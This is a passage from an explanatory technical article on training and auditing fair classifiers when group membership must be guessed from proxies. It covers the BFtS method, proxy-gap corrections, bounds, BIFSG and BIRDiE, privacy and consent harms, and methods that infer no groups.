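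The simple rule of withholding the group labels of the people with the fewest links is effective even though it uses no information about groups or outcomes. It works because a GNN has less information about poorly connected people and tends to make more mistakes on them. The same pattern of missing labels could arise without bad intent, for instance if people who rarely use a social network also leave their profiles incomplete.

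Lina and Silva trained an ordinary GCN estimator with different shares of people's group labels known, and compared the resulting correlation between group and outcome with the true one. When fewer than half the labels were known, withholding those of poorly connected people consistently led to an underestimate of the correlation. The underestimate was larger than from withholding labels at random, or from withholding the labels of people in group 0 with good outcomes and people in group 1 with bad ones.

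The error was largest on the NBA dataset, where Lina and Silva report a discrepancy of up to 433% when the group was known for 20% of players. This figure is presumably relative to the estimate, which would make the true correlation about five times the estimated one. But 20% of this dataset is only about 80 players, so chance may also have contributed.

### Pessimistic guesses

Lina and Silva respond with a system called BFtS ("Better Fair than Sorry"). Its estimator searches for plausible guesses about group membership that make the classifier appear as unfair as possible. If the classifier is fair even on those guesses, it should also be fair on the true groups.

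BFtS has the same three models as FairGNN but trains the estimator differently. With L_C, L_E and L_A as before, and with weights λ and μ, the objectives are:

- Adversary: maximise L_A
- Classifier: minimise L_C + λ L_A
- Estimator: minimise L_E − μ L_A

FairGNN's objective rewards guesses by the estimator that make the classifier look fairer. The minus sign in BFtS reverses this by rewarding guesses that help the adversary, while L_E penalises guesses that contradict the known groups.

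The proxy gap in the original loan example is 14.3 points. A pessimistic estimator might move 3,000 approved applicants out of pseudo-group 1 and 3,000 rejected ones into it. The approval rates for the two pseudo-groups would then be 25.3% and 52.3%, and the classifier would have to change more decisions to close the resulting 27-point proxy gap.

BFtS also changes L_E to protect small groups. Before calculating the loss, it subtracts a margin from the score of the correct group, so that score has to be higher to give the same loss. The margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of known members of the group. For a lender with 80 known members of group 1 and 120 of group 0, the margin is 11% larger for group 1. With 4 and 196, it would be about 2.6 times as large for the smaller group.

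Each training round updates the estimator first, then the adversary and finally the classifier.

### What the theorems guarantee

Lina and Silva's theorems state that, for a given classifier, the estimator finds the guesses with the largest parity gap, and that the classifier minimises this worst-case gap. The argument doesn't need the independent-error assumption. If the estimator can produce the true groups, the true gap is no larger than the worst-case gap.

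One weakness of the proofs is that they leave out L_E and place no limits on the estimator's guesses. The estimator could then put every rejected applicant in group 1 and every approved applicant in group 0, which gives an approval gap of 100 percentage points. The lender could achieve parity only by approving everyone or no one. BFtS needs L_E to prevent this, but with L_E the estimator may no longer find the worst case.

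Second, the proofs assume that the guesses with the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence also have the largest parity gap, which isn't always true. Approval rates of 0% and 10% have about three times the divergence of 45% and 60%, but their parity gap is 10 points rather than 15.

A related result is more useful in practice. Lina and Silva argue that BFtS's pseudo-groups diverge at least as much as pseudo-groups guessed independently of the classifier. Poor independent guesses can make the pseudo-groups look almost identical, which leaves the classifier with hardly any training signal. BFtS's pessimistic guesses make this less likely.

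### Results against FairGNN and RNF

Lina and Silva compared BFtS with several methods, including RNF, introduced in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021). RNF can work without known groups. It trains a deliberately biased model and assigns people to pseudo-groups based on that model's confidence. It then pairs people who have the same outcome but different pseudo-groups, averages their representations and retrains only the last part of the classifier on these averages. The RNF paper reports that the method reduces discrimination but does not eliminate it, and that it performs worse than a version that uses true groups.

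In the main tests, group membership was known for 30% of people and missing for the rest, who were those with the fewest links. Bail covers 18,876 US defendants, with race as the sensitive attribute, and German covers 1,000 bank clients, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table gives parity gaps in percentage points. The last column shows BFtS with an ordinary cross-entropy loss for the estimator, without the margin for small groups.

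| Dataset | GCN | FairGNN | RNF | BFtS | BFtS, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 19.1 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Credit | 12.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| German | 8.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| NBA | 13.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Pokec-z | 12.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 | not reported |
| Pokec-n | 11.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | not reported |

BFtS had a smaller gap than FairGNN on every dataset, and its F1 scores were equal or up to 2 points higher. But most of the improvements were small, and RNF did slightly better on Credit. This pattern of missing labels made the data look less biased than it was, but FairGNN still removed more than half of the gap on every dataset except German.

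Some of the improvement comes from the margin for small groups rather than pessimism. With the ordinary loss, BFtS was still better than FairGNN on Bail and German, but about equal on Credit and worse on NBA. The margin may also explain why BFtS's guesses were at least as accurate as FairGNN's on all six datasets, since pessimism alone gives no reason to expect this. On Bail, BFtS guessed correctly 63% of the time, compared with 56% for FairGNN.

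Lina and Silva also tested BFtS and RNF with no known groups. In this setting, BFtS trains its estimator on outcomes instead of groups, assuming that the disadvantaged group has worse outcomes. Its parity gaps were 1.1 to 3.6 points smaller than RNF's on all six datasets, although its F1 score was 2.6 points lower on Pokec-n. On German, RNF's gap was 9.4 points, larger than the 8.3 from ordinary training. Known groups still helped BFtS a great deal on some datasets. On NBA, they reduced its gap from 5.2 points to 1.1.

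BFtS also has some practical advantages. Lina and Silva chose its weights by F1 score and its final model by average precision, another measure of accuracy, so neither choice required knowing the true groups. Training on Pokec-z took about 16 minutes, compared with 23 for FairGNN, because BFtS doesn't train a separate estimator first.

### The cost of planning for the worst case

Pessimistic guesses about group membership sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily when the data is less biased than they imply. On Bail, BFtS sometimes made the data look more biased than it was, and Lina and Silva acknowledge that this leads to a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Lower values of μ gave higher accuracy but less fairness. A lender that doesn't know people's true groups can't tell whether the accuracy it gives up is closing a real gap between them.

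An imaginary gap can also direct the correction at the wrong people. The pessimistic estimator tends to put rejected applicants in the disadvantaged group because they were rejected. Its errors therefore depend on the classifier's decisions, which violates the independent-error assumption. If the guesses are too pessimistic, the classifier may get worse at distinguishing people who would repay from those who wouldn't, without treating the true groups more equally.

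This risk is greater for a lender with few group labels. L_E keeps the estimator's guesses plausible by comparing them with known labels, and BFtS had about 20,000 of these in its main tests on Pokec-z. With 200, the estimator could fit almost all of them and still make pessimistic guesses about everyone else.

A lender can also calculate the worst case without training the model for it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) derives upper bounds on how inaccurate a model's risk predictions could be within the true groups, using only proxies for those groups. Calculating these bounds doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but they can be too loose to be useful.

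The loan example shows how wide the bounds on the parity gap can be. Suppose the lender approves 40% of each pseudo-group and knows the estimator's error rates. In the worst case for group 1, the 15,200 approvals in pseudo-group 1 include all 6,000 mislabelled members of group 0, and all 24,800 approvals in pseudo-group 0 go to members of group 0. The lender would then approve 23% of group 1 and 51% of group 0. At the other extreme, it would approve 58% of group 1 and 28% of group 0. So even when the estimator labels 86% of applicants correctly, a proxy gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 28 points against group 1 or 30 points in its favour.

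Pessimism is easier to justify if the lender has reason to think that answers are missing in a pattern that hides the gap, for example because rejected members of group 1 rarely respond to its survey. If the lender chose the 200 people at random and nearly all of them answered, this danger is small.

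## Checking the result against true groups

An earlier example showed that the lender's classifier can have a proxy gap of zero and a true gap of 15 points. Training on pseudo-labels directly reduces the proxy gap, so a low value mostly confirms that the training worked as designed. To learn about the true gap, the lender needs data on people whose group it knows, or a defensible assumption about the estimator's errors.

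### Measuring the gap directly

The simplest check compares approval rates between groups, using people whose true group is known. Their data must not have been used to train the estimator or the classifier, choose the weights or decide when to stop training.

Suppose the lender has 200 such people, 80 in group 1 and 120 in group 0, and approves 30% and 50% of them. The standard error of the gap is

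√(0.3 × 0.7 / 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) = √(0.00263 + 0.00208) = 0.069

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 13 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 7 to 33 points. A small measured gap would be just as hard to interpret.

To find the sample size for a margin of 2 points, write the group sizes as 0.4n and 0.6n and solve for n:

n = (1.96 / 0.02)² × (0.21 / 0.4 + 0.25 / 0.6) = 9,604 × 0.942 ≈ 9,000

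Small groups require much larger samples. If group 1 made up 2% of applicants, the lender would need a random sample of about 103,000. Checking equal opportunity also requires a larger sample, because only applicants who would repay count. If 32 of the 80 and 72 of the 120 would repay, and their approval rates were also 30% and 50%, the margin of error would be 20 points. The lender also never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

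Pseudo-labels can make this check more precise without any assumption about their errors, though the people whose group is known must still be a random sample. The lender sorts all 100,000 applicants into four sets by pseudo-label and decision. In each set, it uses the people whose group is known to estimate group 1's share, then multiplies that share by the size of the set. Adding the results for each decision gives estimates of how many members of group 1 were approved and rejected, and therefore of both groups' approval rates. With the estimator in the loan example, the margin falls from 13 points to about 10, and a margin of 2 points requires about 4,600 people whose group is known instead of 9,000.

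A lender that knows the groups of only 200 people can't use the same people for training and for the audit, and holding back 50 for the audit would give it too few to measure the gap. A second survey after training would avoid this conflict. Xin and colleagues also point to trusted third parties, which could hold demographic data and run the comparison without revealing anyone's group to the company.

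### Dividing by the shrinkage factor

A lender that knows its estimator's error rates can correct the proxy gap by dividing it by the shrinkage factor q₁ − q₀, which is 0.713 in the original loan example.

The correction works only under the independent-error assumption, which fairness training can break. A partial safeguard is to audit with a second estimator that uses different information, such as surnames. If the two corrected gaps differ by more than chance would explain, the assumption fails for at least one estimator.

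The factor must also come from the same population. Suppose the estimator still labels 80% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 as group 1, but group 1 now makes up 20% of applicants instead of 40%. The factor falls to 0.61, and dividing by the old factor would understate the gap.

When the assumption holds, much less data is needed. With 200 people of known group, the 95% margin on the factor is about 0.10, so the corrected gap lies between 17.5 and 23.3 points, whereas the direct check on the same people gave a range of 7 to 33 points.

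### Three weak proxies

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading an uncorrected proxy gap can be. On COMPAS, with race guessed from names, some models had proxy gaps of about 2 points and true gaps of more than 10. The proxies also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, although the decision trees were actually fairer.

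Their remedy estimates the proxies' error rates without knowing anyone's group, by using three proxies and counting how often they agree. Suppose each of three proxies has the same error rates as the lender's estimator, and the proxies make their mistakes independently. Each one assigns 38% of applicants to group 1. Any given pair agrees on group 1 for 26.2% of applicants, and all three do so for 20.54%. With p for group 1's share, and a and b for the shares of groups 1 and 0 that a proxy labels as group 1:

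pa + (1 − p)b = 0.38
pa² + (1 − p)b² = 0.262
pa³ + (1 − p)b³ = 0.2054

The solution is p = 0.4, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. Swapping the groups gives a second solution, which the lender can rule out if it knows that the proxies do better than guessing. Two proxies would provide only the first two equations, too few for three unknowns.

The full method has four steps:

1. Apply the three proxies to every applicant.
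2. Count how often each combination of guesses occurs, separately among approved and rejected applicants.
3. Solve for the group shares and the proxies' error rates in each set.
4. Use these to convert the pseudo-groups' approval rates into those of the true groups.

The method allows error rates to differ between approved and rejected applicants, so it doesn't need the independent-error assumption. It does assume that the proxies' errors are unrelated to each other among people of the same group. Three models that all use surnames would violate this assumption, since an unusual surname would probably cause errors in all of them. Zhu and colleagues recommend proxies trained on different data, and suggest a chi-squared test as a rough check of independence. Without true groups, the test can't show whether the errors are independent, because useful proxies all predict the same thing and so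 agree more often than chance even when their errors are unrelated.

The table gives the method's errors on COMPAS as a percentage of the true gap, which was about 20 points. The ranges cover seven models, and the proxies were right 69% of the time on average.

| Estimate of the parity gap | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Proxy gap, no correction | 41–51 |
| Soft labels | 58–67 |
| Three proxies, separate error rates for each prediction | 15–45 |
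| Three proxies, one set of error rates for everyone | 11–31 |

The theory supports the version with separate error rates, but that version was barely better than no correction for several models and slightly worse for two. All three proxies used names, so their errors were probably related. Using one set of error rates for everyone worked better, but it again relies on the independent-error assumption.

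On face photographs, the separate version had errors of 5% to 20%, compared with 7% to 78% without correction. Conditions were favourable because Zhu and colleagues had only one real proxy, added random errors to its guesses and simulated the other two proxies from those noisy guesses. They also used the corrected gap as a training constraint. Training on the noisy labels left a true gap of 5.8 points, compared with 1.5 to 4.5 for the corrected versions and 2.1 for training on true groups.

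Zhu and colleagues prefer weak proxies partly for privacy, since a guess that is often wrong reveals less about a person. A guess that has a 40% chance of being wrong for every person satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. A naturally weak proxy gives no such guarantee, because it may be wrong about 40% of people and still be almost always right about those with distinctive surnames. The guarantee requires deliberately added noise. Three guesses about the same person also reveal more than one does. If each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, and the combined ε is 1.2.

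### Bounds on the true gap

Even if a lender has no people whose true group is known and makes no assumption about errors, it can still work out which true gaps are possible. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) study an auditor with two separate datasets, one containing decisions and proxies, such as surname and address, and the other containing proxies and true groups. The auditor can't link any person's decision to their true group. They prove that such data can't determine the true gap exactly, however large the datasets, unless the proxies perfectly predict the group or the decision.

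In the loan example, the lender knows how many people in each pseudo-group belong to group 1 and how many it approved, but not how many of the approved people belong to group 1. If a pseudo-group has n people, of whom m belong to group 1 and k were approved, the number of approved members of group 1 is at least m + k − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of m and k.

| | Pseudo-group 1 | Pseudo-group 0 | Total |
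|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants (n) | 38,000 | 62,000 | 100,000 |
| True members of group 1 (m) | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved (k) | 12,600 | 29,400 | 42,000 |
| Fewest approved members of group 1 | 6,600 | 0 | 6,600 |
| Most approved members of group 1 | 12,600 | 8,000 | 20,600 |

The data are consistent with any approval gap from 42.5 percentage points against group 1 to 15.8 points in its favour, including zero and the correct figure of 20 points against it. At the first extreme, the lender approves 6,600 members of group 1 (16.5%) and 35,400 members of group 0 (59.0%). At the second, it approves 20,600 members of group 1 (51.5%) and 21,400 members of group 0 (35.7%).

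Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges with real data. They used 14,903 US mortgage applications and guessed race from county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap, but also zero. The sampling error was small, so more applications would hardly have narrowed the ranges. Surnames might have narrowed them, but the data had none.

A lender is better placed than an outside auditor to audit its own classifier. The classifier's decisions depend only on the applicants' features, so proxies that include all those features predict the decisions perfectly, and the range shrinks to a single value. Soft labels give the correct covariance for the same reason. But the lender would need accurate group probabilities given every feature, and 200 labels are unlikely to provide them.

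Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, derive worst-case gaps from less information. Their formula uses only the size of each pseudo-group, its rate of positive predictions, and how often the estimator makes each kind of error. It applies to true and false positive rates, and they note that it extends easily to demographic parity. For the loan example, this version also gives a worst case of 42.5 points.

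The formula requires the rate in each pseudo-group not to be too close to 0% or 100%. For the lender, this means approving between 16% and 84% of pseudo-group 1 and between 13% and 87% of pseudo-group 0. The lender can check this condition from its own data, which it can't do for the independent-error assumption.

Bharti and colleagues also work out which classifiers have the smallest worst-case gap. If the estimator makes both kinds of error equally often, these are the classifiers with a proxy gap of zero. Otherwise, a small proxy gap in one direction is better. The difference hardly matters in the loan example, where 8% of applicants are missed members of group 1 and 6% are wrongly included. Approving 40% of each pseudo-group has a worst case of 30 points, as calculated earlier, and the best classifier has one of 29. This minimum depends on the estimator's overall error rate of 14%:

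(0.14 / 2) × (1 / 0.4 + 1 / 0.6) = 0.29

To guarantee a gap of at most 2 points in this way, the estimator would have to be wrong about fewer than 1% of applicants.

Bounds are therefore most useful with very accurate estimators. Bharti and colleagues tested theirs on chest X-rays, using a model that predicted patients' sex with 2.3% error. Adjusting the diagnostic classifier's predictions reduced the worst-case gap in true positive rates from about 10 points to 6. But removing the proxy gap left a smaller true gap than this adjustment did, so a better guarantee doesn't always mean a fairer classifier. The adjustment also uses each person's pseudo-label when making the decision, which training on pseudo-labels avoids.

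### How thresholds exaggerate a gap

Under the independent-error assumption, a proxy gap is always smaller than the true gap. Real audits sometimes overstate the true gap, which shows the assumption can fail badly. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this happens.

In their examples, a high-income neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live. Hard labels assign all 100 residents to their neighbourhood's majority group, while soft labels count each resident as 70% the majority group and 30% the other. Under policy A, the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. Under policy B, it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the high-income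 neighbourhood, and 20% and 30%, respectively, in the low-income one. The table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points.

| Policy | True gap | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 46 | 18 |

Hard labels exaggerate the gap under policy A because the errors depend on income. The 30 mislabelled members of the disadvantaged group are the ones who got loans, and the 30 mislabelled members of the advantaged group are the ones who didn't. Soft labels give the exact gap under policy A because neighbours are treated alike whatever their group. Under policy B, neighbours from different groups have different chances of getting a loan, and soft labels understate the gap when members of the advantaged group have better chances than their neighbours from the other group.

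Chen and colleagues then examined about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race, using the racial makeup of each applicant's neighbourhood as the proxy. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. Soft labels understated these gaps because most people lived in areas where White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

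The overstatement grew with the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who remained classified lived mostly in segregated areas, where approval rates were lower. But Chen and colleagues don't recommend a low threshold, because its smaller error came from two biases that happened to offset each other.

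### Proxy race and car insurance prices

Xin and colleagues matched their 1.85 million North Carolina voters to car insurance prices, so they could compare price gaps by self-reported race with gaps by BIFSG label. They assigned each voter the average monthly price for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group would pay than White voters. The middle column shows the gap that would remain if labelling errors mixed the groups but were otherwise unrelated to price.

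| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing only | BIFSG label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The error counts account for the middle column. About 22% of the voters labelled Black were White, which pulls that group's average down to $2.08 above the true White average. About 11% of those labelled White were Black, and together with other mislabelled voters they raise that group's average to $0.37 above the true White average. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71.

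Mixing alone would therefore have hidden about a third of the gap between Black and White voters, but the BIFSG labels overstated the gap by 29%. After adjustment for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the labels still overstated it by 31% ($2.27, compared with $1.74 by self-reported race).

The likely reason is that BIFSG's errors depend on where people live. It tends to assign people to the locally dominant group, so it exaggerates the racial differences between ZIP codes. Labelling errors also remained related to price after Xin and colleagues controlled for each ZIP code's racial makeup and economic conditions. The size of the effect may not carry over to other audits, because everyone of the same age and sex in a ZIP code had the same price in this dataset, which makes location-related errors unusually important.

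### BIRDiE

BIRDiE, a method described in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023), uses surnames to correct this kind of error. It assumes that surname doesn't help predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the same other recorded characteristics. Among people who match on place and those characteristics, any difference in approval rates between surnames must then come from the surnames' different racial makeup.

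For example, suppose two surnames are equally common in an area. Group 1 makes up 90% of the people with the first surname, and the lender approves 32% of them. It makes up 10% of those with the second, and the lender approves 48%. With a₁ and a₀ for the two groups' approval rates:

0.9a₁ + 0.1a₀ = 0.32
0.1a₁ + 0.9a₀ = 0.48

The solution is a₁ = 0.30 and a₀ = 0.50, a gap of 20 points. Soft labels would give 33.6% and 46.4% for these values, a gap of 12.8 points. BIRDiE applies the same reasoning to many surnames and places at once, using a statistical model that takes BISG probabilities as input.

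McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, where the share registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between Black and White voters. The most popular existing method based on BISG estimated this gap at 24.1 points, while BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5, reducing the error by about 80%.

BIRDiE's assumption fails if decision-makers discriminate by name, though this is less of a worry for a classifier that never receives the surname. The assumption can also fail when racial categories are broad. For example, the surname Gupta suggests Indian ancestry within the category "Asian", and Indian Americans differ from other Asian Americans in income. Chasalow and colleagues, who include one of BIRDiE's developers, think its assumption is often more credible than the one behind soft labels, but both methods need accurate probabilities. *Principled Frequentist Estimation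 of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a version of BISG that uses only surnames, which can avoid some problems with location but gives less precise estimates.

### What to report

An audit of a classifier trained on pseudo-labels should include:

- the number of people of known group in each group, how the lender chose them, how many answered, and whether they played any part in training, tuning or stopping
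- both groups' approval rates among these people, and the gap with its direction and 95% margin
- for equal opportunity, the number of people with a known group and outcome, and how the lender dealt with rejected applicants
- the proxy gap, and whether the pseudo-labels came from the estimator used in training
- the estimator's error rates within each true group, with margins and the population they come from
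- any corrected gap, with the assumption behind it and the evidence for that assumption
- the range of true gaps that the data allow without the assumption
- results with soft labels and at several confidence thresholds, with the share of people left unclassified at each
- the same figures for an ordinary classifier, and the accuracy of both

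## Harms and legal limits of inferring sensitive attributes

An estimator built to make lending fairer can also be used to find members of group 1. In the loan example, it labels 38,000 applicants as group 1, 32,000 of them correctly.

### Reuse and leaks

If a manager at the lender wanted to keep group 1 out, rejecting everyone with pseudo-label 1 would exclude 80% of the group and only 10% of other applicants. Discrimination doesn't require a very accurate estimator, and any estimator good enough for fairness training could probably be used this way.

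Inferred categories have already been misused. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers hide housing adverts from people based on their "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from their activity on the site. Facebook had created the category for marketing, but a fairness team's pseudo-labels would have allowed the same exclusion.

Pseudo-labels also increase the damage from a data breach. Before training the estimator, the lender has a record of which group 200 people belong to. Afterwards it also has a guess for each of the other 99,800. A thief who assumed that everyone labelled 1 belonged to group 1 would be right 84% of the time. The 6,000 people wrongly labelled 1 could be treated the same way as real members, which may include violence if the attribute is religion or sexual orientation.

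The estimator can leak too, and anyone who obtains it can use it on people who never applied for a loan. How much this matters depends on the data behind the estimator. BISG uses published census statistics, so anyone with a list of names and addresses can already run it. A leaked estimator trained on a private survey and a social network lets outsiders make inferences they couldn't make before.

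### What a fair model can reveal

A company that keeps its group labels secret can still reveal something about them by announcing that its model is fair. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) studied an outsider trying to learn the groups of people in a model's training data. The outsider can see the model's predictions for those people and has a separate set of people whose groups are known.

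The outsider first trains an ordinary estimator to guess everyone's group. If the owner has made the model fair but it looks unfair on those guesses, some of them must be wrong. The outsider then changes as few guesses as possible to make the model look fair, starting with the least confident.

This always improved the outsider's guesses in experiments on three census datasets. With models adjusted to satisfy demographic parity, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.8% on Adult, from 86.0% to 87.5% on a dataset about public health insurance, and from 71.5% to 76.4% on a newer income dataset. Stricter fairness generally improved the guesses more. Equal opportunity improved them much less, because it covers only people with a positive outcome, who were a minority in these datasets.

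Keeping the fairness criterion secret was a weak defence. An outsider can measure the model's fairness gaps on people whose groups are known, and assume that the owner tried to close the smallest one. For models that satisfied demographic parity, this worked nearly as well as knowing the criterion. According to Ferry and colleagues, differential privacy doesn't prevent the correction either, because it hides the influence of individuals and the attack relies on statistics about whole groups.

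The experiments used models trained on true groups. The risk is probably smaller with pseudo-labels, since the model is fair only with respect to the lender's guesses. An outsider who used that fairness to correct their own estimates would move them closer to the lender's guesses, including the wrong ones. The attack also adds only a few points to what the first estimator achieves alone, so most of the risk comes from how predictable people's groups already are.

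### Who gets misclassified

Most of the name-based tools compared earlier misclassify Black voters far more often than White voters. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) also found large inequalities in who was misclassified. It tested four tools for gender and four for race against the self-reported gender and race of 19,924 academic authors.

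Errors also depend on where people live. Xin and colleagues found that in the average ZIP code, BIFSG labelled about 540 too few people Black and 700 too many White. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond its expected share, BIFSG labelled about 122 more people Black. (The formula in the paper has the sign reversed, but its text and overall counts imply this direction.) Black people in mostly White areas are therefore the most likely not to be counted as Black.

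When a lender trains on labels with these errors, the fairness terms reward it for approving people who look like members of group 1. In the earlier example where the proxy gap was zero, the lender approved 80% of the group 0 members it had mistaken for group 1, but only 25% of the group 1 members it had missed. A fairness programme can therefore fail to help the people it was meant for because their names or addresses are unusual for their group.

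Some people have no correct label. Either value of a binary gender label is wrong for a non-binary person, and a single race label misdescribes someone with parents of different races. More training data can't fix this because the problem is the categories. A survey can offer more options and let people choose several, but an estimator can only return the categories it was trained on. Small categories also have few known members, so a lender with 200 labels would be tempted to merge them into "other", and then couldn't see how it treats each group.

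### People who did not agree

The lender knows the group of the 200 applicants who answered a survey. Some of the others presumably chose not to answer, but the estimator assigns them a group anyway, so refusing no longer keeps the information from the lender. *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) calls this the "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people volunteer can reveal the same thing about everyone else.

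In a social network, people have even less control over what others can infer about them. Most friendships in Pokec-z are between users from the same region, so a user's missing region is easy to infer from friends who list theirs. Deleting the user's own data doesn't do much to prevent this.

The lender could ask applicants for permission to guess their group, but anyone who agrees would probably also be willing to state it, and a true answer is more useful. Guesses are valuable mainly for people who don't answer. Letting them opt out would respect more of their wishes, but those who opt out could differ systematically from those who don't, and the missing data may hide a real gap between groups.

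Zhu and colleagues acknowledge growing concern about inferring sensitive information without consent. They propose using weak proxies, which reduce what the lender learns about each person but don't address the lack of consent.

### Deletion, third parties and weak proxies

Pseudo-labels are needed only during training, because the finished classifier doesn't take them as input. The lender can then delete them, but if it keeps the estimator and the applicants' files, it can recreate them in minutes. Deletion protects people only if the lender also deletes the estimator and, ideally, the survey answers. It then has to rebuild what it deleted when it retrains the classifier or checks whether the gap has returned.

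A trusted third party could hold the applicants' group labels instead. The lender would send it each applicant's decision and receive only the approval gap between groups. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse (2020) used a version of this to measure discrimination against guests. An outside partner judged the race that hosts would perceive from guests' names and photographs, and Airbnb analysed the results only after steps were taken to prevent it from linking them to individual accounts.

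Having a third party measure the gap works better for an audit than for training, because each answer reveals a little about applicants' groups. If the lender could ask for the exact gap, reverse one applicant's decision and ask again, the direction of the change would reveal that person's group. Rounding the answers would stop this simple attack. But training needs thousands of answers, and Ferry and colleagues describe earlier work in which a company reconstructed the groups after a third party repeatedly told it whether its latest model was fair.

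Weak proxies protect people in a different way, through noise in the labels, but that noise also weakens the fairness terms. Suppose an estimator is right about only 60% of each group. It would label 48,000 applicants as group 1, of whom half would be members, compared with 40% of all applicants, so a leaked list would reveal little about anyone on it. But the factor q₁ − q₀ would fall from 0.713 to 0.19, and a true gap of 20 points would appear as less than 4. An adversary that saw only the lender's decisions would have a training signal about a fourteenth as strong as with the original estimator.

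### The harm of not measuring

Refusing to guess applicants' groups doesn't make the lender's decisions fair. If it approved 42% of each group, it would make the same number of loans overall, but 4,800 more would go to members of group 1. A lender that never estimates anyone's group may not discover this shortfall. The practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed were familiar with this problem.

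Chen and colleagues could study approval gaps in US mortgage lending because mortgage lenders have to record race. The rule is different for other consumer credit, and Bogen and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference. This suggests that sensitive attributes are inferred partly because of how the laws are written. If lawmakers allowed or required lenders to ask for these attributes, with limits on how they use the answers, there would be less reason to infer them.

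The case for measuring is strongest when someone will act on the result. An organisation that estimates everyone's religion, finds a gap and changes nothing creates the risks of inference without the benefits. Measurement also requires inferring the attribute for far fewer people than training does. A lender with 100,000 applicants could estimate its gap from a sample of 10,000.

### Methods that guess no group

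Some methods avoid the problem by never assigning anyone to a group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) uses distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The lender chooses the size of the smallest group it wants to protect, say 20% of applicants. DRO then minimises an upper limit on the average prediction loss of any group at least that large, whoever its members are.

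Training ignores everyone whose loss is below a cut-off. For everyone else, it squares the amount by which the loss exceeds the cut-off, which makes each person's influence on the classifier proportional to that excess. With a cut-off of 0.4, an applicant with a loss of 1.2 has eight times as much influence as one with a loss of 0.5, because the excesses are 0.8 and 0.1. The program adjusts the cut-off during training.

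Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned about services that retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it. The next version learns from fewer of them and works even worse for those who remain. DRO can prevent this by limiting the loss on every sufficiently large group.

One weakness is that the applicants with the largest losses may have nothing in common. Some may have defaulted because of an illness that nobody could have predicted, and others may have the wrong outcome on record. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, therefore let an adversary choose the weights, but only as a function f of people's features and outcomes:

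weight of person i = 1 + f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / (average of f)

The adversary is trained to raise the weighted loss, and the classifier is trained to lower it. A person whose f is three times the average has a weight of 4, and nobody's weight falls below 1. A simple adversary can't pick out isolated errors, so it has to find regions of the data where the classifier does badly. Lahoti and colleagues report better results for the worst-off groups than with DRO.

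Neither DRO nor adversarial reweighting aims at parity. If a classifier predicts repayment perfectly, they have nothing left to improve, even though the classifier can still have a large parity gap, as in the earlier repayment example. The methods suit a lender whose classifier makes more mistakes about group 1, perhaps because it has seen few examples from that group, but not a lender that wants equal approval rates when its records are accurate but reflect an unequal society.

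Fairwos and RNF, described earlier, also work without known groups, but they still sort people into inferred categories. With any of these methods, the lender needs some group information to check whether the gap has narrowed.

### Auditing and training

A lender can use the same pseudo-labels to audit a classifier or to train one, but the risks differ. An audit needs only group totals, which a separate team can produce from a sample without showing any pseudo-labels to the people who build the classifier. Mistakes in an audit may mislead the lender but don't directly change anyone's loan. Training uses each person's pseudo-label to determine how features affect approval, so mistakes can change who gets a loan.

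Model selection falls between these uses. The lender trains many classifiers without any group information, then uses inferred groups to find the one with the smallest gap between groups among those that are accurate enough. The inferred groups affect decisions only through the choice of classifier. US fair-lending teams often search for less discriminatory models in this way.

### European Union law

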